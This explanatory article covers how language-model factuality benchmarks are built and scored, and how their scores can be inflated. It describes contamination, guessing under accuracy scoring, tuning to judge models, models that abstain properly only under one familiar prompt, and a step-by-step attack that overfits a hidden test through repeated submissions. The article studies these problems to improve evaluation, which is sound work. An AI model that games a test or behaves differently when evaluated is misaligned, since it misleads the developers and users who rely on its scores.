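# Benchmark gaming and held-out test design for evaluating language model factuality

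## How factuality is tested and how a score can mislead

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a grading rule, that measures how often a language model's statements are true. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state a falsehood as confidently as a truth, which researchers call hallucination. Developers report factuality scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. Both assume that a higher score means a more truthful model. That assumption fails if a developer raises the score without improving the underlying ability. This is usually called benchmark gaming, and it can happen without bad intent.

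### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known set, OpenAI's SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Hired trainers wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. The trainers also discarded any question that four sample answers from OpenAI's own models all got right, so the set is hard by design. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% are faulty. But Haas, Yona and colleagues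 (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cited incorrect labels as one reason to build a cleaned version.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a newer closed-book set, *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 professional topics, from case law to programming languages. The firm published only 10% of the questions.

Other tests supply a document and check whether the model sticks to it. FACTS Grounding, built at Google and described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 1,719 items, each of which pairs a request with a text of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces). One item supplies a text on how US courts have read a budget rider that limits federal marijuana prosecutions. The model must answer the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" using only that text. The grader checks whether the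 text supports every claim in the response, so a true statement that the model adds from memory counts against it if the text does not support it.

The third approach is to ask about things that many people get wrong. TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a common but false belief. The best model tested in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, probably because models that imitate human text better also reproduce more human misconceptions. The benchmark counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin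 and colleagues therefore also graded whether answers were informative, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative.

These tests measure different things. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran the same models on several of them and added tests with web search and with images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 on grounded answers (69.9% against 69.6%) but far lower on closed-book questions (30.7% against 55.8%).

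### How a judge model grades an answer

Free-form answers are too numerous for people to grade, so most of these benchmarks use a language model, called a judge model, to grade them. For SimpleQA, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, along with a page of instructions and examples, and returns a letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, with or without the minutes of the goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names both men, even if it expresses doubt about the second. "I don't know" is not attempted, and so is advice to look it up.

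Wei and colleagues checked 300 of the judge's grades by hand and disagreed with two. The check was informal, but the result is plausible because matching a short answer to a reference is easy.

Small differences in the instructions still matter. The AA-Omniscience judge has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for an answer such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. Its instructions are also more lenient about hedging than SimpleQA's. In one of their examples, an answer that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right, is marked as not attempted. SimpleQA's judge must mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect even when the model hedges. A model that guesses while expressing doubt could therefore have more errors on SimpleQA than on AA-Omniscience, even if it knew as much and hedged the same way on both.

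Judging a long grounded response is much harder than grading a SimpleQA answer. Jacovi and colleagues used three language models as judges and failed a response for a single unsupported claim. They chose the instructions that worked best for each judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on about 400 responses. Even then, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% and GPT-4o passed 32%. These percentages are rough because there were only about 60 such responses, and Cheng and colleagues have since switched to newer judges. Still, a grounding score depends more on the judge than a SimpleQA score does.

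### From grades to scores

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and a the number of abstentions, meaning responses that decline to answer or say that the model does not know. Let N be the number of all questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, N = c + w + a, and the usual metrics are:

- Accuracy = c / N. Abstentions count as not correct.
- Attempted accuracy = c / (c + w), the share of correct answers among the questions the model tried to answer.
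- F1 = 2c / (2c + 2w + a), the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy.
- Hallucination rate = w / (N − c), the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Partially correct answers, where a benchmark has them, belong in this denominator.
- Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count zero.

The table gives the scores under three policies for a hypothetical model that can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and would guess right on 9 of the other 60. The last row is an average over random choices.

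| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49% | 49% | 49% | 100% | −2 |
| Abstain on the 60 it does not know | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 100% | 57% | 0% | 40 |
| Abstain on 60 picked at random | 19.6 | 20.4 | 60 | 19.6% | 49% | 28% | 25% | −0.8 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Guessing raises its accuracy by 9 points but lowers its net score by 42, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy favours the policy that produces 51 false statements. The random policy refuses questions regardless of what the model knows, yet it cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 25%. A developer can therefore lower the hallucination rate just by making the model refuse more often, and the rate means little without the accuracy. The net score hardly changes under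 random refusal and rises sharply only when the model abstains on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

A model that refuses every question gets a net score of zero, which would have placed fourth among 36 models when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience. No model came close to that strategy (the most reluctant still attempted 42% of the questions), and scores have since risen a great deal. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the revised benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures is its number of wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. That is more than half of the roughly 21 questions it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate was above 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Users who want few false statements overall would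 therefore read this leaderboard differently from users who want a model that admits ignorance.

F1 is a compromise, and it can rank models differently than accuracy does. On the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.0% for OpenAI's o3 and 55.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, and GPT-5 had the higher F1, 59.7 to 57.6. F1 still rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues showed that a model always gains from a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right. The actual threshold is lower, at half the model's current F1, or about 29% for the careful model in the table. As an alternative, they proposed subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which is how net score works with a penalty of 1 point. With a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct.

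The terms vary between sources. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Its hallucination rate is 26% by OpenAI's definition and 33% by the formula above.

### How a score rises without more truthfulness

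As the table shows, a score can mislead, for example, when accuracy rises because a model guesses more often. A change in training or instructions that makes the model more willing to answer is enough to cause this, without access to the test or any trick. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the extra guessing from new knowledge.

People worry most about contamination, which means that test questions or their answers reach the model, either in training or while it takes the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, collects the known channels. Training data can include the test itself, a paraphrase that a search for matching text will miss, or another dataset derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak through the grader, when a developer repeatedly submits to the same hidden questions and keeps whatever scored well. *Position* (2025), by staff of the competition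 platform Kaggle, recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts its data online or sends it to a model. This standard is strict, since sending questions to a company's servers lets the company keep them but is not evidence that it did. The argument for it is that outsiders usually cannot check whether the company kept them.

A model can also exploit the format. On grounded tests, a vague response contains few claims and so few errors. For example, a model asked what a report says about the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges, and the whole reply would be grounded. Jacovi and colleagues therefore had the judges disqualify responses that did not address the request, which lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. On multiple-choice tests, the wording of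 the options can give away the answer, as it does for many questions in TruthfulQA.

Luck also inflates a score when a laboratory trains many variants of a model and publishes the best result. Suppose twenty variants would each answer 40% of an unlimited supply of questions correctly. On a test of 817 questions, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, and the best of twenty independent scores would average about 43%. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but selection still biases the published score upward.

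Finally, a model can be tuned to the judge. In the FACTS Grounding results, judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. A developer who uses the same judge as a source of reward in training may get a model whose phrasing suits that judge, with no change in how often its claims are true. Using several judges from different companies reduces this problem but costs more. For closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues compared a mixed panel with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, got the same ranking from both, and kept the single judge.

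Any of these can be deliberate. A developer who knowingly trains on the test questions is cheating, but a score can be inflated just as much when a web crawl picks up a copy of the benchmark, or when a team makes a hundred reasonable design choices and checks each against the same test. In each case the model overfits to the test, meaning it does better on the test's own questions than on new questions of the same kind. Readers can't infer anyone's intentions from the size of that gap. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time, and connects it to Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistic becomes a worse measure once people compete on it.

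Models can also be trained on the kind of task a test uses, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue is acceptable or at least unavoidable in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, such as about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU. The difference between new and old models became small and statistically insignificant. When they gave the extra training to only some of the older models, a gap of similar size appeared. Nobody had broken a rule, but the newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU reflected greater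 skill at multiple-choice questions rather than extra knowledge. The lesson is general, although the study covered only models from 2024 or earlier with at most 70 billion parameters.

For factuality, the obvious skill of this kind is abstaining when unsure. Teaching a model to abstain is legitimate and useful if the resulting model fits the second row of the table, but nearly worthless if it fits the third.

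### Learning a fact and memorising a test item

Leaked questions are harder to detect in factual tests than in most tests of reasoning. If a mathematics problem leaks, an examiner can change the numbers, and a model that only memorised the answer will fail. An examiner can't change a fact, such as who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model trained on the IEEE's list of winners and a model trained on a leaked copy of SimpleQA will both correctly answer "Michio Sugeno". Developers are also supposed to train models to learn facts from text. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions, and the closed-book part of the FACTS suite includes only answers that appear in Wikipedia, because models have probably been trained on it. Finding an answer in the training data is therefore not evidence of contamination.

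Leaked items make a score misleading because readers use the 4,326 questions as a sample to estimate how a model does on millions of other facts. A model that has memorized the answers can get up to 4,326 more questions right, but it is no more accurate on other facts.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of memorisation. Verbatim memorisation means that the model can reproduce the rest of a training text exactly when given its beginning. Factual memorisation means that it can answer questions about a fact it has met only in documents. Stylistic memorisation means that it reproduces the look of a text, such as its formatting and characteristic phrases, with different content. To study these separately, the team generated documents about invented events, which no model could have met before, and mixed them into ordinary web text as 5%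 of the training data. Judged by their answers to questions, models learned least from plain structured lists of the facts and more from varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. When the invented documents made up half or all of the data, the models memorised the text word for word with no observable period of generalisation. An answer key resembles the plain list more than the varied documents, so a leaked test may well be a poor way to teach usable facts, though this is an inference. The team also warns that some of its results could reflect familiarity with the invented texts in general rather than with the individual facts.

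Asking for the same fact in another form does not reliably separate memorised test answers from learned facts, because models recall learned facts inconsistently too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable during training. Among facts that a model could already produce in some other format, only 49.7% were available as answers to open questions by the expected point, and 72.3% as answers to multiple-choice questions. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models on 600 queries and found a similar inconsistency. A model may, for example, give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life. So failure on a reworded question is weak evidence that a model memorised the test, and success does not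 rule that out. A single answer can rarely settle the matter, so researchers have to compare groups of questions, such as published and unpublished ones.

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to study how scores can mislead. Theoretical work shows which scoring rules favour guessing and how quickly a reused test becomes unreliable, but only under assumptions that real laboratories may not meet. Controlled experiments, in which researchers deliberately leak test material or hide the question, show that a mechanism works and how large its effect can be, but not how common it is in commercial models. Observations of released models reveal gaps and habits in the systems people use, but the training data is mostly secret, so the cause can only be inferred. Case reports, such as those on leaderboard disputes, document what particular companies and testers did, but give little evidence of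 how often others do the same.

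## Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring gives no points for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date gives it about a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this incentive central to its explanation of why chatbots still make things up. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a first version in September 2025. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

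Accuracy scoring gives no credit for abstaining. Whatever a model believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining never maximises expected accuracy. A developer who compares many versions of a model and keeps the most accurate will therefore tend to keep one that guesses, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### The guessing threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than the zero for abstaining when

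p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, raises the threshold to 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. At t = 0.75, a model gets 0.75 points if it abstains and p points on average if it answers, so it should again answer only when p is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they found it simpler to understand.

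Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and many human exams do it. Students know the marking scheme before they start, but most benchmarks that penalise errors apply the penalty afterwards, without including it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want developers to add these rubrics to the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because leaderboards rarely include specialised hallucination tests.

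### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, the researchers examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two are for single tests: SWE-bench, in which models fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Of the ten different tests used across the four leaderboards, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions suggest a lower score for a reply that does not help the user (3 or 4) than for a fair reply that contains factual errors (5 or 6).

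The researchers surveyed only ten tests, which they chose for popularity. Most measure reasoning, coding or instruction following, not factuality. HELM's full collection also includes tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer, such as a bias test that asks who planted a bomb without giving enough information to tell. The survey is still good evidence that the headline scores of mid-2025 didn't distinguish errors from abstentions, but it doesn't measure how much those scores influenced what developers built.

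On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, the ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points.

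The researchers then told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed, at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more correct, so it had mostly been right to abstain. o4-mini's lead on the plain test disappeared once both models guessed, so that lead had come from guessing.

### The experiment with stated and unstated rubrics

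Kalai and colleagues also ran a deliberately simple experiment to test whether a developer would have reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran every SimpleQA question through Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Invented answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next, and the mitigation relies on this. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers without the check.

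In the unstated condition, the models saw only the question, so one set of answers could be scored at every penalty. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt stated the reward for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The table shows scores for penalties of 0 (accuracy) and 1 (net score). Each cell gives the baseline score, then the score with the mitigation.

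| Model | Accuracy, unstated | Net score, unstated | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

With no rubric stated, the mitigation lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the mitigation cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 questions but also removed 7 correct ones. About a fifth of the answers it withheld were right, and for the other models the share was roughly a quarter to a third. Withholding correct answers lowers accuracy, while avoiding errors doesn't raise it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, giving an answer that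 has a 20% or 30% chance of being right lowers the expected score, and the mitigation improves the score of all four models.

A penalty for wrong answers is enough to cause this reversal, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. When the prompt does state the scoring rule, models adjust to it. Even without the mitigation, stating the rule raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. Claude Opus 4.5, which often abstained when given only the questions, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess. Its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, so most of the original gap reflected willingness to guess.

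The mitigation also won under the open rubric with no penalty, but I would not lean on that result.

The rubric rules out abstaining there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining when the answers disagreed. The gain of 1 or 2 points comes from having two attempts to choose from, and a developer could presumably use the same method under ordinary accuracy scoring. The mitigation takes three model calls per question, and the researchers did not adjust for the extra calls.

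At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, even though they were told the scoring rule, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. The mitigation raised their scores at these penalties too.

### Do benchmarks cause hallucination?

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text.

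Later training is supposed to remove these errors but only partly succeeds, and the dispute is over why. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise benchmark scores at every stage, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm, so it is hard to get a method adopted if it reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, for example by training one model under two scoring rules and comparing the results. Their own example also shows that accuracy alone does not decide which models are released, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

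*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two reasons a model may state a falsehood without separating them empirically. The model may be unable to retrieve the fact, or training may have rewarded it for not abstaining. The paper proposes to separate these causes by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs.

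There is some evidence that a scoring rule shapes a model's behaviour when developers use it directly as a training reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors could drive a model to abstain on everything. This makes the incentive account more credible, but a leaderboard influences training much less directly than a reward does. The evidence so far supports the claim that accuracy scoring fails to discourage hallucination, but it does not establish how much of today's hallucination would disappear if leaderboards changed.

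*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining, because it only computes the next token, and that incentives can change the style of what it generates but not the need to generate something. But GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions when asked plainly and on 1.5% when told never to abstain, which is good evidence against this view. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. A weaker objection remains, that a model may lack a reliable internal signal of when to say it.

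Other accounts attribute hallucination to causes besides benchmark scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's answer to claims that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale* also points to training on human ratings, since raters prefer responses that agree with them. If that is an important cause, changing how benchmarks are scored would not address it.

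### Choosing a penalty

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty is compatible with that ranking.

The choice of penalty can determine whether a model looks useful. With a penalty of 1, the SimpleQA figures above give GPT-5-mini a net score of −4.8 and o4-mini one of −56.2, so both do worse than a model that refuses every question. GPT-5-mini beats constant refusal only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.77 of the credit for a correct answer.

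Kalai and colleagues would handle this by stating the penalty and testing each model at several penalties. A model that does well at all of them can control when it abstains, and nobody has to agree on one correct penalty. They acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. An open-rubric score therefore measures how well a model follows an explicit rule, which may differ from how it behaves by default. They still see a role for tests with unstated rubrics, in which the model would have to judge how serious an error would be, although it is difficult to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

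*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends replacing a single score with a curve that shows how much useful output a model must give up to reach each error rate. It argues that many reported reductions in hallucination only move a model along its existing curve by making it refuse more. A real improvement shifts the curve, so that the model gives more useful answers at the same error rate. A curve is harder to put on a leaderboard than a single number, but it prevents developers from presenting a model that is more cautious as one that knows more.

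### Tuning abstention to the test

A penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but developers could then train models to abstain in whatever way the test rewards. Moon's experiments suggest this is a real risk, at least for small models. Moon tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompts used the open-rubric wording of Kalai and colleagues.

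At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The rate had little room to rise, but it had plenty without the line, and there the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did.

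Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its beliefs. Models were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model was inconsistent on 40%. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be correct. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

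Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" it answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same sentence again made it answer 93% of the questions. The method worked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which at an unseen threshold of 75% scored higher than it would have by always refusing.

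Although nobody in this study was trying to game a benchmark, a model that learned to abstain only when given one familiar instruction could score well on a benchmark that always used it, then go back to guessing in ordinary use. An obvious precaution is to vary the wording and thresholds and keep some of them unpublished. Moon recommends reporting whether a model's decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it answers, as well as how often it abstains.

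The larger commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, even in the supplementary tests, so their near-total insensitivity to the threshold may not apply to larger models. Larger models can also follow the threshold poorly, though. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

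According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with coding and creative work. A benchmark made up only of hard questions would not detect these side effects.

### Scoring the model's uncertainty directly

Some alternatives score a model's confidence as well as its answer. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with the same stated confidence has the worst possible error.

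Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, criticises penalty scoring for depending only on the answer a model gives. Consider two models that each assign 40% probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the second puts 21% and 39% on them. Both give the correct answer and get the same net score, but the first is much closer to giving a wrong answer.

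Burns's distributional correctness score separates them. In its basic form it is

(p_c − P_w) × (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability on the correct answer, P_w the total on wrong answers and p_idk the probability on "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. A user can weight errors more heavily by multiplying P_w by a penalty L, which gives the same guessing threshold as before, L / (1 + L).

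Burns applied the score to 12 existing benchmarks and six small open models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge test MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 68%. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B's net score was about zero, but its distributional score was −34 on the same scale of −100 to 100, because it gave so much probability to wrong options.

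The score is informative about models that have not been trained to maximise it, but it would probably become less so if developers trained for it. Suppose a model estimates that its best answer has probability q of being right, and it puts probability S on that answer and the rest on "I don't know". Its expected score is (2q − 1)S², so the best choice is to claim certainty (S = 1) if q is above 50% and to abstain completely (S = 0) if q is below 50%. A model that followed this policy would show no intermediate uncertainty, and its distributional score would equal its net score. Burns accepts that the score does not reward honest probabilities, but argues that factual questions have definite answers, so the aim is trustworthy behaviour rather than a calibrated forecast. The method also needs the model's probability for every option, which is easy to obtain for an open model on a multiple-choice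 test but much harder for free-form answers or for commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

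## What theory says about reusing and hiding test questions

Reusing a test can make it less reliable even if no question leaks. A developer learns a little about the hidden answers from each score, and using that information to choose the next model may produce one that suits those particular questions. Statisticians have worked out how fast this can happen, assuming the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool. A model's true accuracy is defined as its accuracy on the whole pool.

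### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a developer finishes k models before the test and then runs all of them on the same n questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. The probability that any of the k measured scores is more than ε from its true value is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n)).

With 95% confidence, every measured score lies within ε of the true one. For 100 models and 1,000 questions, ε is 6.4 percentage points. It is 4.3 points for a single model and only 8.0 points for 10,000 models, because k, the number of models, is inside a logarithm. The number of questions affects ε more. With 4,326 questions, the size of SimpleQA, ε for 100 models falls to 3.1 points.

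### The best of many

Publishing only the best of many variants biases the score upward, but the bias grows slowly with the number of variants. If 20 variants of a model each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 1,000 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 53%, or 3 points too high. With 100 variants the excess would be 4 points, and with 1,000 it would be 5.

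These figures assume independent errors, but real variants share many mistakes. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together and no variant gains an advantage. Selection depends only on the questions where the variants differ. If each pair of variants differs on a share d of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, the expected excess is about 1.87 × √(d / 2n). Independent errors correspond to d = 50%.

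Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of agreement for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, while independent errors would be expected to give 62%. With 85% agreement, d is 15% and the excess in the example falls from 3 points to 1.6. Variants of a single language model may well agree even more often.

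### Choosing each model after seeing earlier scores

The bound requires each model to be independent of the test questions. It no longer applies if the developer uses earlier scores to design the next model, because that model then depends on the questions through those scores.

When a developer uses each score to decide what to build next, a guarantee has to cover every model the developer might end up with. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, and each value could lead to a different model, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible next models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, so the error bound grows roughly as √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. For 100 models and 1,000 questions, the bound is about 59 percentage points, which is practically no guarantee.

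Blum and Hardt show that errors of order √(k/n) are achievable, with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the questions right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

On 1,000 questions, each kept list is right about 1.3 points more often than chance, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final submission should score about 57% with 100 random lists and about 71% with 1,000. Submitting the single best list instead would score 54% and 55%, respectively. Because the final submission is built from random guesses, it would score about 50% on new questions.

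The attack is harder to carry out on free-form questions. A random guess at who won an award is almost never right, so the attacker would need a short list of plausible answers for each question. Mania and colleagues cite evidence from Feldman and colleagues that more possible answers reduce this kind of overfitting.

Honest analysts can get inflated scores in a similar way. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common procedure on random data. Each of the 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst used half of the examples for training and held out the rest, then chose 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out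 half because the analyst had also used those examples to choose the attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy that limits how much each score reveals. The developer can use the training set freely but has access to the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
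2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model is not overfitting by much.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

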